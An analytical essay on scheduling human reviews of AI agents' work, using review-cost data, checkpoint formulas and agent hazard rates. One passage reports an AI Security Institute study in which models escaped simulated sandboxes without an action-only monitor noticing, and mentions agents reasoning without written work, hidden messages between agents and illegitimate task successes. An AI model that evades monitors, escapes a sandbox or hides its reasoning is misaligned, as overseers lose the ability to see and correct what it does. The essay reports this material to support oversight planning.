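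*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) reports an eye-tracking study of 32 software practitioners reviewing short Python files. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as AI-generated and swapped the labels between participants, so that each labelled passage was also seen without its label. Participants looked at labelled passages for longer, by up to 60% where the code was more complex, but the length of their eye movements suggests they did not scan them any more closely. If the whole migration took 60% longer to review, its 16 hours of reading and testing would become almost 26, perhaps with no more errors found.

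In the experiment, participants had up to ten minutes per file, and the files averaged 77 lines. At that pace, a reviewer reads about 46 lines in six minutes. An agent can produce far more than that in an hour, so *b* = 6 describes either an agent that writes little code or a reviewer who reads selectively.

Size seems to affect what reviewers catch as well as how long they take. Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment by Singh and others in which 385 developers decided whether to accept revisions to a piece of code. The developers accepted more of the incorrect revisions when the code was more complex, and labeling the author as human or AI made no clear difference. Farrag cites a 2015 finding by Bosu and others that a smaller share of review comments is useful when a change touches more files. Neither result shows how review time grows with size, and complexity is not the same as size.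 But both fit the idea that large batches are disproportionately hard to review, and that reviewers who don't spend the extra time miss more errors.

Reviewers often don't have enough time. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 47% of respondents said that at least half the time they met changes that were too large, and 35% said that at least half the time they reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted. Both problems had become more common since AI-written code arrived.

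*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern at a company that set out to double the number of changes each engineer merged. The study followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests over 28 months. The added changes were larger, the number of changes per reviewer roughly doubled, and people increasingly approved changes without comment. Yet the company did not reverse or repair merged changes any more often than before. The silent approvals may have been mostly harmless, or automated reviewers, which soon covered more of the changes than people did, may have caught what people missed. Silent approvals also make *b* hard to estimate, because the records don't distinguish a reviewer who works quickly from one who approves without reading.

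### Returning to a job after doing something else

The evidence on the fixed overhead is thinner. *DeputyDev* states that every review has an overhead regardless of size, and that switching between tasks is the largest part of it. It gives a hypothetical example in which a 10-line change takes 10 minutes to review and a 100-line change takes 50. The 90 extra lines take 40 extra minutes, or about 27 seconds each, which leaves a fixed overhead of about five and a half minutes. *A Roadmap on Modern Code Review* (2024) reports that developers also name context switching as one of the main obstacles to good reviews, but this doesn't tell us how many minutes it takes.

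The fixed part of a review used to be much larger. Newman and colleagues describe modern code review as a lightweight replacement for code inspection, in which people with assigned roles, such as moderator, met to go through the code together. Reviewing an hour's work at a time would have been impractical because no code could be approved until everyone had met. Online tools have removed the meeting, but reviewers still have to recall what the job involves. Some of the 24 developers Newman and colleagues interviewed said they now switched between tasks more, while others regarded this as a normal part of their work.

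Interruptions may also burden reviewers more through stress than through lost time. *The cost of interrupted work* (Mark, Gudith and Klocke, 2008), the interruption study that *DeputyDev* cites, is subtitled "more speed and stress". If reviewers hurry to make up for an interruption, a timesheet will understate its effect on them. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 56% of respondents agreed that reviewing drained them more than it did before AI-written code, and 24% disagreed.

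A good handoff note probably shortens the time a reviewer spends recalling the job. In *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (2026), reviewers finished sooner when an agent's description of its change had a clearer structure. The study is observational, though, and agents may write clearer descriptions for easier changes.

The fixed time per review, *a*, may also depend on the interval between reviews. A reviewer who looked at the migration an hour ago remembers it better than one who last saw it on Thursday. If *a* is only five minutes when reviews are an hour apart, the 160 reviews take 13.3 hours of fixed time instead of 40. The total then falls from 56 hours to 29, about the same as reviewing every three hours with *a* at 15 minutes. Treating *a* as constant could therefore overstate the time needed for short intervals, at least for a reviewer who does little else between reviews.

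### When the agent writes down less of its reasoning

A reviewer can often read an agent's reasoning as well as its code. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that several of the properties that let people track what agents do are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they anticipated.

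A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), gives some of the institute's figures. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. Models tested earlier had solved only problems that would take about six minutes. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* gives a similar range of roughly 15 to 40 minutes using different tasks, but the estimate is imprecise because the model solved so many of them.

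A reviewer with less reasoning to read finishes sooner, which lowers the measured *b*. If reading the agent's written reasoning took two of the six minutes, omitting it would cut the time to read and test the migration from 16 hours to under 11. But the reviewer would also know less about why the agent did what it did. To be equally confident in the work, they would have to run more tests or reconstruct the reasoning themselves, which could easily take longer than the two minutes saved.

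An agent's actions alone can be a poor guide to what it is doing. AISI had models try to escape from simulated sandboxes, which are closed environments that limit what an agent can reach, while an automated monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. This was a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the figure excludes the 64% of runs in which it refused to try. The monitor also caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. A person reading a list of the agent's actions might do better or worse than the monitor, but wouldn't see the agent's reasoning either.

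### Estimating the two costs from a team's own records

A team that already reviews agent work can replace the assumed 15 minutes and six minutes with its own figures. For each review, it needs the hours of agent work covered and the minutes the reviewer actively spent. *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (2023) describes two measures used at Meta. The relevant one here is TimeSpent, which covers the time engineers spend viewing changes. The other, TimeInReview, includes time when a change is waiting for review. A team without a tool that records viewing time can use the method in *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (2018), which counts the time from when a reviewer opens the work to when they finish, minus breaks.

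Suppose the median review takes 27 minutes for two-hour batches and 63 minutes for eight-hour batches. The six extra hours of work added 36 minutes of review, so *b* is six minutes per hour of work. Two hours of work account for 12 of the 27 minutes, so *a* is the remaining 15 minutes. With more batch sizes, the team can fit a straight line to all the reviews. Its slope is *b*, and its value at zero hours of work is *a*. Medians are safer than averages because a single review left open overnight can distort an average.

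Review speed, which is lines of code divided by hours of review, makes reviewers look slow on small changes even when they read every line at the same pace, because the hours include a fixed amount of time that doesn't depend on the size of the change. *Mining Code Review Data to Understand Waiting Times Between Acceptance and Merging* (2022) lists review speed among the standard measures.

The reviewing tool doesn't record the minutes a reviewer needs to leave other work and get back into it afterwards, which belong to *a*, or the time the reviewer spends running tests outside the tool, which mostly belongs to *b*. A few reviewers could record this time in a diary for a week.

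The team should also vary the review interval deliberately across similar jobs. Most teams presumably check risky work more often, and each hour of risky work takes longer to review. Otherwise, short batches will take extra time to review because they contain riskier work, and a line fitted to the data will overestimate *a* and underestimate *b*.

The same records can show whether review time grows linearly with batch size. With the figures above, a 24-hour batch should take two hours 39 minutes to review. If it takes much longer, large batches are disproportionately hard to review. The team can also compare early and late reviews of same-sized batches to find out whether reviewers are rereading old work. With six-hour batches, the tenth review should take 51 minutes, like the first, but it would take six and a quarter hours if the reviewer reread everything from the beginning.

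If the 24-hour batch takes much less time than predicted, reviewers probably skimmed it. The team can test this by planting known errors in batches of different sizes, then removing any that reviewers miss. The 2018 experiment measured the time from the opening of the change to a comment that correctly identified each defect. If reviewers find most of the planted errors in three-hour batches but few in 24-hour ones, the times recorded for the long batches are too short for a proper review, and the team should exclude those times when it estimates *b*.

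## Calculating an even interval between reviews

A company that has estimated *a* and *b* can calculate how often to review. The best interval minimizes the sum of the fixed cost of reviewing and the cost of redoing spoiled work.

Computer operators faced the same choice fifty years ago. If a program that ran for many hours crashed, they had to restart it from the beginning unless they had saved its state along the way, and saving also took time. Young (1974), in *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval*, observed that operators relied on rules of thumb with little justification, and derived a formula to replace them. For an IBM computer that ran for an average of 14.7 hours between failures and took 15 seconds to save, the formula gave a save interval of 21 minutes. Daly (2006), in *A higher order estimate of the optimum checkpoint interval for restart dumps*, made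 the formula more accurate for computers that fail often. Researchers and engineers still use Young's version, according to *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (2024).

### The square-root rule

Suppose a person reviews an agent's work after every *L* hours, measured by how long the work would take a person. The agent may finish an hour of work in minutes. Each hour of work then has three costs.

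The fixed cost of a review is spread over *L* hours, so it adds *a*/*L* to each. Reading and testing add *b*. The third cost is rework, which depends on the hazard rate *h*. An error is equally likely to come early or late in the interval, so the agent works on top of it for half an interval, on average, before the next review. If an hour of rework costs *w*, the expected cost of rework is *hwL*/2. The total for each hour of work is

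C(L) = a/L + b + hwL/2

As *L* grows, the first term falls and the last one rises. The total is lowest where its slope, −a/L² + hw/2, is zero, which gives

L* = √(2a/(hw))

This is Young's formula, with the cost of a review in place of the time taken to save a checkpoint. Because of the square root, the best interval only doubles when the fixed cost of a review quadruples or when the agent makes a quarter as many errors.

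At the best interval, *a*/*L* and *hwL*/2 are equal, so a company can quickly check its interval without a formula. If it spends much more on getting reviewers into and out of reviews than on redoing spoiled work, it is reviewing more often than these two costs justify.

The per-item cost *b* drops out because, as before, it is the same at every interval. It still has a small effect through *w*, since someone also has to read the replacement for any spoiled work.

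Young assumed that operators notice a computer failure almost as soon as it happens, whereas an agent that has misread a database keeps working. A crash loses the work done since the last save, while an agent's error loses the work done from the error until the next review. Both losses average half an interval, so the same formula applies. Engineers can shorten the pause for each save by doing most of the saving in the background while the program runs, but a review takes just as much of the reviewer's time whether or not the agent waits.

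### A worked example

The figures here are illustrative. A reviewer who costs $150 an hour spends 15 minutes on the fixed part of each review, so *a* is $37.50. An hour of rework costs $60, which covers running the agent, reading the new work and the delay. The agent has a 50% time horizon of five hours.

To get *h* from the horizon, assume for now that the agent is equally likely to go wrong in every hour. Its chance of getting through *t* hours without a spoiling error is then e^(−ht). This equals one half at five hours, so *h* is ln 2/5, or 0.139 per hour. The best interval is

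L* = √(2 × 37.50/(0.139 × 60)) ≈ 3 hours

With a 20-hour horizon, *h* falls to 0.035 and the best interval is about six hours. The next table shows what happens with the five-hour horizon if the company chooses a different interval. It leaves out reading and testing, which cost $2,400 over the 160-hour migration at every interval.

| Interval | Fixed review cost per hour of work | Expected rework per hour of work | Sum | Sum over 160 hours |
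|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 minutes | $50 | $3 | $53 | $8,500 |
| 1.5 hours | $25 | $6 | $31 | $5,000 |
| 3 hours | $12.50 | $12.50 | $25 | $4,000 |
| 6 hours | $6 | $25 | $31 | $5,000 |

Multiplying the best interval by *r* multiplies the varying cost by (r + 1/r)/2. Halving or doubling the interval therefore raises that cost by 25%, and quartering it raises the cost by about 112%. Reviewing every four hours instead of every three raises it by only 4%, so the company can wait for a natural break in the work. Young likewise called his answer a design goal that operators would not always hit exactly, because they could often save only at the end of a step.

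The formula is an approximation that works best when *L* is short compared with the average time between errors, which is 7.2 hours here. At longer intervals, two errors may fall between the same two reviews, and redone work may also contain errors. A fuller calculation divides the cost of each stretch, including its review, by the hours of sound work the agent completes before its first error, and gives an interval of 2.8 hours instead of three. In Daly's simulations of computers, the approximation works well when a machine crashes once a day and takes five minutes to save, but breaks down entirely when the machine crashes every 15 minutes.

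The formula assumes that the reviewer can tell where the error entered and keep the work done before it. If the company has to discard all the work from the interval, each error wastes twice as much and the best interval shrinks to about two hours.

### When review costs more than the formula assumes

If reviewers reread everything at each review, the effect over a job of *T* hours is the same as adding *bT*/2 to the fixed cost. With *b* at $15 and *T* at 160 hours, that adds $1,200 to a fixed cost of $37.50, and the formula gives an interval of about 17 hours. An agent with a five-hour horizon would almost certainly go wrong in that time, so the figure is unreliable. It still shows that a company whose reviewers reread everything would gain more by stopping the rereading than by adjusting the interval.

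If large batches are disproportionately hard to review, the best interval is shorter. Suppose, as earlier, that review takes an extra minute for every pair of hours. Each hour added to the interval then raises the cost of an hour of work by about $1.25, and the optimum falls from 3 hours to 2.6. The effect is stronger for a better agent. With a 20-hour horizon, the optimum falls from 6 hours to about 4, because the agent makes so few errors that the difficulty of reviewing a large batch becomes the main reason to keep batches small.

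### Adding a price for safety

So far, the only reason to review early is to save on rework. A company may also want to limit how long an agent can act without anyone looking, which the opening example valued only as 28 hours of unexplained review time. The simplest way to include this is to add a cost *sL* to each hour of work, where *s* is the amount the company would pay, per hour of work, to have its reviews one hour closer together. The best interval becomes

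L* = √(a/(hw/2 + s))

A company that has never considered the matter has in effect set *s* to zero.

A company can also use the formula to find the value of *s* that its current review interval implies. For the best interval to be half the one calculated from rework alone, *hw*/2 + *s* must be four times *hw*/2, so *s* must be 3*hw*/2. In the example, this is about $12.50. A company that reviews every hour and a half is therefore acting as if it would pay $12.50 more for each hour of agent work, or $2,000 over the migration, to bring its reviews one hour closer together. If it reviews every hour, the implied *s* is about $33. Managers may find it easier to judge whether $33 is too much than to come up with a figure from scratch.

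The safety term matters more as agents improve.

| 50% horizon | Best interval with *s* = 0 | Best interval with *s* = $12.50 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 3.0 hours | 1.5 hours |
| 12 hours | 4.7 hours | 1.6 hours |
| 20 hours | 6.0 hours | 1.7 hours |
| 40 hours | 8.5 hours | 1.7 hours |

If the calculation leaves out safety risk, the interval between reviews grows without limit, in proportion to the square root of the agent's horizon. Including safety risk caps the interval at √(a/s), which is 1.7 hours here, however reliable the agent becomes. A deployer who lengthens the interval with every new model assumes that the only risk in a long unsupervised run is having to redo the work.

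*s* is hard to estimate. For a company using someone else's model, *s* should cover only the chance to interrupt a harmful plan, since pauses do little to shorten the model's horizon. A term that rises steadily with *L* also describes some dangers poorly. If an agent could delete the company's backups within two hours, a review every three hours is too late, however little or much reviews cost. Here, Farquhar and colleagues' rule about unacceptable harm puts a ceiling on *L*, which the company should use if it is lower than the calculated interval.

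### Whether an agent is equally likely to fail in every hour

The calculation of *h* assumed a constant hazard rate. Ord (2025) proposed this in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* to explain METR's early results. Under this assumption, an agent with a 50% chance of completing each day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work, and its success rate halves with every further day. More generally, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success.

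Ord found that this one-parameter curve fitted the results roughly as well as METR's two-parameter curve. He suggested that long tasks consist of many steps, any of which can make the whole attempt fail, and that agents are poor at recovering from earlier mistakes. People appeared to do better. They completed about half of the 1.5-hour tasks and more than 20% of the 12-hour tasks, whereas a constant failure rate would have them completing about 6% of the 12-hour tasks.

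Hamilton (2026) then fitted a curve that allows the hazard rate to change. Under this curve, called a Weibull distribution, the chance of getting through *t* hours is

S(t) = e^(−(t/λ)^κ)

Here λ sets the overall error rate and κ sets how the rate changes over time. The rate is constant if κ is 1 and falls as the work goes on if κ is below 1. Hamilton found a κ between about 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models and about 0.37 for people. Bigger models had lower error rates overall, but their κ was not clearly closer to the human value.

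In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord changed his mind and wrote that agents probably do not have a constant hazard rate, because Hamilton's estimate of κ was significantly below 1 for every model. Agents therefore do worse than Ord's original model predicts on tasks shorter than their 50% horizon, and better on longer ones.

The evidence does not settle which curve is right. Hamilton's curve fitted better than METR's for seven models and worse for another seven. The two give similar estimates for tasks that agents complete between 20% and 80% of the time, but differ greatly outside that range. According to Ord, the task length that an agent completes 99% of the time is one-twentieth as long under Hamilton's curve as under METR's.

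There is also reason to doubt that the failure rate falls within any single job, because both analyses compare tasks of different lengths, and some tasks are harder per hour than others. Suppose half the tasks have a half-life of two hours and the other half 20 hours, with a constant failure rate within each group. The agent would complete 72% of two-hour tasks. If one constant rate applied to all tasks, it would then complete 26% of eight-hour tasks. The mixture gives 41%, because nearly all the successes at that length are on the easier tasks. Ord pointed out in his first paper that mixing tasks could produce a falling rate.

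In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had Claude read 95 failed runs in full and mark the earliest error that led to each failure. The median error came 18% of the way through the run. If the error rate were constant, the median would be that early only if the agents succeeded at such tasks about 2% of the time, so the finding fits a rate that falls over the course of a run. But most of the runs were short attempts at research questions, and an annotator told to look for the earliest error will tend to find an early one.

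If errors also occur 18% of the way through the interval between reviews, the agent builds 82% of the interval's work on top of them, rather than half. The best interval in the example then falls from 3 hours to 2.3 hours.

Hamilton's curve makes little difference to the interval. Suppose the company starts a fresh agent after each review, and κ is 0.7. With a five-hour horizon, the fuller calculation still gives 2.8 hours, although each hour of sound work costs about 8% more. With a 20-hour horizon, it gives 5.2 hours instead of 5.8. The change is small because two effects nearly cancel out. A fresh agent makes more errors in its first hour, which favors shorter intervals, but each new start adds another error-prone first hour, which favors longer ones.

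Daly's case for even spacing depends on a constant hazard rate. If the same agent continues after each review and its hazard rate falls, the company has a reason to review more often at the start than later.

### Whether splitting a job makes it more likely to fail

Hamilton's result seems to count against dividing a job among several agents. If each agent is most likely to fail at the start, a chain of agents repeats that risky period with every new agent. For example, a single agent with a five-hour horizon and a κ of 0.7 completes an eight-hour job 38% of the time. If the job is split into eight one-hour pieces, each agent completes its piece 80% of the time, but all eight succeed only about 17% of the time.

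The arithmetic is correct, but it leaves out the reviews. A failure in the first hour would ruin the other seven, but with hourly reviews the company finds it after an hour and repeats only that hour. The table assumes that a reviewer checks each piece when it is finished, that the agent repeats the whole piece if it is wrong, and that each review takes 15 minutes plus six minutes per hour of work.

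| How the job runs | Chance that all pieces succeed without review | Agent-hours needed with review and retries | Reviewer time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run of 8 hours | 38% | 21 | 2.8 hours |
| 2 pieces of 4 hours | 31% | 14 | 2.4 hours |
| 4 pieces of 2 hours | 23% | 12 | 2.6 hours |
| 8 pieces of 1 hour | 17% | 10 | 3.5 hours |

With one-hour pieces, the job needs about 10 agent-hours instead of 21. Dividing it into two or four pieces even saves reviewer time, because reviewers also have to check every failed attempt, and a failed eight-hour run takes them over an hour.

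The gap widens for longer jobs. With a 40-hour horizon and the same κ, one agent would complete the 160-hour migration 16% of the time, while ten agents working for 16 hours each would all succeed only 2.6% of the time. With review and retries, the ten pieces take about 230 agent-hours, compared with about 1,000 for the single run.

A falling hazard rate is a reason not to replace the agent, but a company can still pause it, check its work and let it continue. The agent then keeps whatever it has learned about the job. However, the company gives up the protection that a clean start offers against hidden messages and leftover files, so a high *s* may still favor a fresh agent.

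Retries may be less effective than the table suggests, because its figures are calculated as if each attempt were independent. In 56 of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the error was in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again if someone had restored its earlier state. A reviewer who finds such an error has to correct the plan or policy before the agent tries again.

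Reviewer time usually costs more than agent time in calculations like these. Suppose an agent takes 80 steps for each hour of work at 22 cents a step ($17.60), and a reviewer spends 12 minutes checking the result ($30). Review is then 63% of the cost. That share falls to 46% if the review takes six minutes, or rises to 79% if it still takes 12 minutes but steps cost 10 cents. Cheaper agents therefore do little to reduce the total, but they do reduce *w*, which lengthens the best interval. If *w* fell from $60 to $15 in the worked example, leaving little more than the cost of reading the replacement, the best interval would double to six hours.

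### When reviewers miss errors

The retry table assumes that reviewers catch every failed piece and never reject a good one. If they catch 90% of failed pieces, whatever their size, the finished job is sound 82% of the time with eight one-hour pieces and 86% of the time with a single run. If they catch only half, the figures fall to 39% and 55%. Splitting the job makes the result worse in both cases because reviewers have eight chances to miss a failure instead of one.

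The result changes if small pieces are easier to check. Suppose reviewers catch 90% of failures in one-hour pieces but only 70% in eight-hour runs. The job is then sound 82% of the time if the company splits it and 67% if it doesn't. The case for short intervals depends heavily on this difference in detection, which the company can measure by planting errors.

The square-root rule's result depends on what happens to an error after a reviewer misses it. If each later review has the same chance *c* of finding it, the agent works on top of the error for an average of *L*(1/*c* − 1/2) hours, compared with *L*/2 when *c* is 1. When *c* is 1/2, rework triples and the best interval falls from 3 hours to 1.7. But if reviewers read only new work, as software reviewers usually do, a missed error may stay hidden until the final test. Reviewing more often then helps only by improving the chance of catching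 the error the first time.

### Which time horizon to use

Current models have much longer horizons than the five hours in the example. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives horizons of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. If we count the working week in the November update by Kinniment and colleagues as 40 hours and leave safety out of the calculation, the rule gives an interval of 8.5 hours. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, this interval will double about every seven months.

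A company should treat 8.5 hours as a rough estimate. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, partly because METR has so few long tasks. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) lists 228 tasks, of which 31 take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that leaving out the tasks METR has made public cut the estimate for Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to just over seven.

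The interval grows with the square root of the horizon, so this uncertainty is less serious than it looks. Horizons of 5.3 and 66 hours give intervals of 3.1 and 10.9 hours. A company that assumed a 12-hour horizon would review every 4.7 hours. Its varying cost would be about 9% above the minimum if the true horizon were 5.3 hours, and about 39% above if it were 66 hours.

A bigger problem is that the 50% horizon is a poor measure of reliability over short stretches of work. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* summarizes a METR report from May 2026, which put the best public models at about 12 hours for 50% success but only 1.5 hours for 80%. With a constant hazard rate, the 80% horizon would be nearly four hours. Calculating *h* from the 80% figure raises it from 0.058 to 0.149 and shortens the interval from 4.7 hours to 2.9. A company that plans to review every few hours needs to know how often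 agents fail within that time, so the 80% horizon is the better guide.

Review intervals shorter than half an hour may bring little benefit. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed METR's results for 26 models and found that tasks taking a person 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking two minutes. If pieces of one job behave like separate tasks, a five-minute piece is about as likely to fail as a 30-minute one, so cutting half an hour of work into six pieces mostly creates more chances to fail.

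METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models do worse on tasks its own employees assign than on the more easily checked tasks in METR's original suite. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) puts the gap at 80% success at a factor of 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google, relative to METR-style horizons estimated from the models' benchmark scores. If *h* were 33 times as high as a 40-hour horizon implies, the rule would give an interval of about an hour and a half instead of 8.5 hours. According to Metavert, METR also judged at least 16% of the successful runs on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate.

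A company can estimate *h* better from its own records than from any of these horizons. If reviewers found eight spoiling errors in 160 hours of similar work, *h* is 0.05 and the best interval in the example is five hours. With so few errors, the true rate could reasonably be less than half or almost double 0.05, but the best interval only varies from about 3.6 to 7.6 hours across that range. The count leaves out errors that nobody noticed, so a company with hurried reviewers will underestimate *h* and choose an interval that is too long.

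## Placing checkpoints unevenly or adjusting them as the work goes

The square-root rule spaces reviews evenly because it assumes that every hour of a job is equally likely to go wrong and that every review takes equal effort. Neither assumption is quite true of the migration. Designing the new database is riskier than converting the fortieth settings page, and the company learns something about its agent's reliability from each review. A company can use this information to decide where to place its reviews.

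### Working backwards from the end of the job

Zhou and colleagues first watched eight people supervise AI agents on tasks such as planning a trip or filling a shopping cart. Most of them checked the result and, if it was wrong, went through the agent's history to find the first wrong step. They then corrected the agent and had it redo everything from that step on. Seven of the eight disliked having to wait until the end to check.

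The researchers used this pattern to calculate the best places to check. Suppose a user has approved the first *i* steps and will next check after step *j*. The expected time from there to the end of the job is

T(i, j) = c + P(no error) × V(j) + Σ P(first error at step m) × [d(m − i) + r(j − m + 1) + V(m − 1)]

Here *c* is the time a check takes, *d* is the time to inspect one step when looking for an error, and *r* is the time the agent needs to redo one step. The sum covers every step *m*, from *i* + 1 to *j*, at which the first error could occur. V(i) is the expected time if the user chooses the best *j*. When the user finds the first error at step *m*, they know all earlier steps are correct, so the calculation continues from step *m* − 1. The formula omits the time spent explaining corrections, because every error needs a correction no matter when the user finds it.

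The formula refers to later values of V, so the researchers solve it from the end. In their example, an agent has five steps, which it gets right with probabilities of 0.7, 0.7, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.85, and *c*, *d* and *r* are all one unit of time. If the user has approved four steps, the only choice is to check after the fifth:

V(4) = 1 + 0.15 × (1 + 1 + V(4))

which gives 1.3/0.85, or about 1.5 units. If the user has approved three steps, they can check after step 4, which leads to an expected 3.1 units, or wait until step 5, which leads to 2.4. Waiting is better. Continuing back to the start gives a complete plan.

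| Steps approved so far | Best next check | Expected time remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | After step 5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | After step 5 | 2.4 |
| 2 | After step 5 | 3.2 |
| 1 | After step 3 | 5.5 |
| 0 | After step 2 | 7.5 |

If nothing goes wrong, the user checks after steps 2 and 5. If the first check reveals an error in step 2, the user has approved only step 1, and the next check moves to step 3. The expected total of 7.5 units compares with 9.7 for a single check at the end and 9.0 for a check after every step. (None of these totals includes the agent's first run through the five steps.)

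In a test of the method, 48 people supervised a simulated agent whose work contained planted errors. The tasks were filling a shopping cart (8 steps, with the agent's accuracy set at 87.5% per step), editing an image (12 steps, 91%) and playing the cooking game Overcooked (16 steps, 93%). Tasks took an average of 228.86 seconds with checks placed by the formula, 13.54% less than the 264.70 seconds they took with one check at the end. Each check also took 38% less time, because people had to think only about the most recent steps. Of the 48 participants, 39 preferred the intermediate checks.

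The benefit of intermediate checks depended heavily on where the error was. They reduced the time taken by about 29% for early errors and about 2% for errors in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% for late errors. A late error spoils little work, and the checks before it took time without finding anything.

These savings probably overstate what a company would gain. The 13.54% comes from 144 pairs of trials, each with an error. At the accuracies the researchers assumed, about a third of real runs would contain no error, and in those runs intermediate checks only add time. People also spent 78% of their time on a task waiting for the agent. Intermediate checks saved time mainly because the agent had less to redo, but people spent more time confirming. If a company's reviewers do other things while the agent works, the extra confirmation time would matter more to the company than the shorter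 wait.

The formula also assumes that a user who checks after an error will always see it. The experiments in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) give reason to doubt this. People reading a standard list of an agent's steps missed small errors with large effects. A redesigned display helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully change their accuracy.

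More reliable agents need fewer checks. For a 16-step image-editing task, Zhou and colleagues calculate that a user should check after nearly every step if the agent gets at most 70% of steps right, but only at the end if it gets 99% right. The migration may still need more than one review even at 99%, because an agent that reliable has an 85% chance of completing 16 steps without error but only a 20% chance of completing 160.

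The exact placement may matter less than the number of checks. The researchers also simulated users who checked at random points, 5,000 times for each checking rate. The calculated schedule was only slightly faster than the best random one, which had the same number of checks. A company that can't estimate the error rate of each step can therefore get most of the benefit by choosing a sensible number of checks.

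### When later reviews take longer

Some work goes wrong without containing any single wrong step. A literature review can drift away from what its reader wanted, because the reader never fully explained it. Luo and Ding model this kind of work as *T* stages, with *K* reviews after stages s₁ to s_K, and look for the schedule that minimizes

J = Σ E[(wₜ − Zₜ)²] + Σ c(sₖ)

The first sum is the expected squared difference between what the agent delivers, wₜ, and what the person wanted, Zₜ, added up over all the stages. The second is the total effort of the reviews. Luo and Ding assume that the agent drifts further from the person's wishes with every stage since the last review. Each review removes a fixed share of the error in the stages it covers, leaving a fraction κ. Nothing corrects the stages after the last review. The person rereads the whole draft each time, so later reviews take more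 effort.

Under these assumptions, the gaps between reviews should never shrink as the work goes on. Suppose a schedule has a gap of five stages followed by a gap of three, with reviews after stages 5 and 8. Swapping the gaps moves the first review to stage 3. The total drift stays the same because the gap lengths are the same, but the reviewer now reads three stages at the first review instead of five. The same swap improves any schedule with a longer gap before a shorter one. If every review takes the same effort, the swap saves nothing, and the best gaps are equal or differ by one stage.

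Luo and Ding provide a procedure that finds the best schedule for a simple version of the model, in which drift grows steadily and review effort is proportional to the length of the draft. The procedure starts with a gap of one stage before each review and none after the last, then assigns the remaining stages one at a time to the gap where an extra stage adds least to the combined penalty for drift and review. An extra stage adds more to this penalty if the gap is already long. It also adds more if the gap comes early, because reviewers then have more to read at every later review.

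This example has ten stages and three reviews, with κ = 0.2 and η = 0.4, where η is the burden of reading a stage relative to the drift each stage adds. The gaps start at 1, 1, 1 and 0, which leaves seven stages to place. Adding a stage to the first gap adds 0.2 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.6 to the total, compared with 1.2 for the second gap, 0.8 for the third and 1.0 for the stretch after the last review. The first of the seven therefore goes to the third gap, where another stage would then add 1.0. Once all seven are placed, the third gap has received four, the second gap two and the final stretch one. The gaps are then 1, 3, 5 and 1, so the reviews fall after stages 1, 4 and 9.

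This schedule has a total loss of 11.0, compared with 12.0 for nearly even reviews after stages 2, 5 and 8. Part of the advantage comes from leaving one stage unreviewed at the end instead of two. Evenly spaced reviews after stages 3, 6 and 9 also leave one stage unreviewed and have a loss of 11.8, so uneven spacing reduces the loss by about 7%.

The saving depends on how much reviewers reread. If η is 0.04 instead of 0.4, the same procedure puts the reviews after stages 3, 6 and 10, which are almost evenly spaced. Reviewers in the migration mostly read new code, so the argument for bunching reviews at the start is weak there.

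Luo and Ding tested several schedules with an AI agent that wrote the "related work" sections of 40 research papers, paragraph by paragraph, and built ten web pages, section by section. The table shows the average quality scores out of ten, with standard errors.

| Reviews after stages | Related work | Web pages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.93 ± 0.16 | 4.36 ± 0.28 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 4.86 ± 0.18 | 6.21 ± 0.30 |
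| 1, 3, 6 | 4.94 ± 0.12 | 7.74 ± 0.21 |
| 1, 4, 9 | 5.06 ± 0.18 | 7.04 ± 0.23 |
| 2, 5, 8 | 5.01 ± 0.13 | 7.56 ± 0.20 |
| 7, 8, 9 | 5.05 ± 0.12 | 6.58 ± 0.26 |

In each study, the same language model played both the reviewer and the judge, and no people took part. The reviewer had either the real related-work section or a document describing the intended page to compare with the draft.

Some review clearly scored better than none, but the scores give little evidence about where the reviews should fall. The best schedule beat the nearly even one (2, 5, 8) by 0.05 points for related work and 0.18 for web pages, both within the reported errors. For web pages, the schedule with the most steeply rising gaps (1, 4, 9) scored half a point below the nearly even one. For related work, three late reviews scored as well as any other schedule.

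The early schedules did involve less reading. In the related-work study, reviewers read about 30% less text when reviews came after stages 1, 3 and 6 than when they came after stages 2, 5 and 8. But earlier reviews always involve less reading when reviewers reread the work from the beginning, and the experiment wasn't needed to establish that. In the web-page study, the researchers simply defined the cost of a review as its stage number.

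### Lengthening the interval after good work

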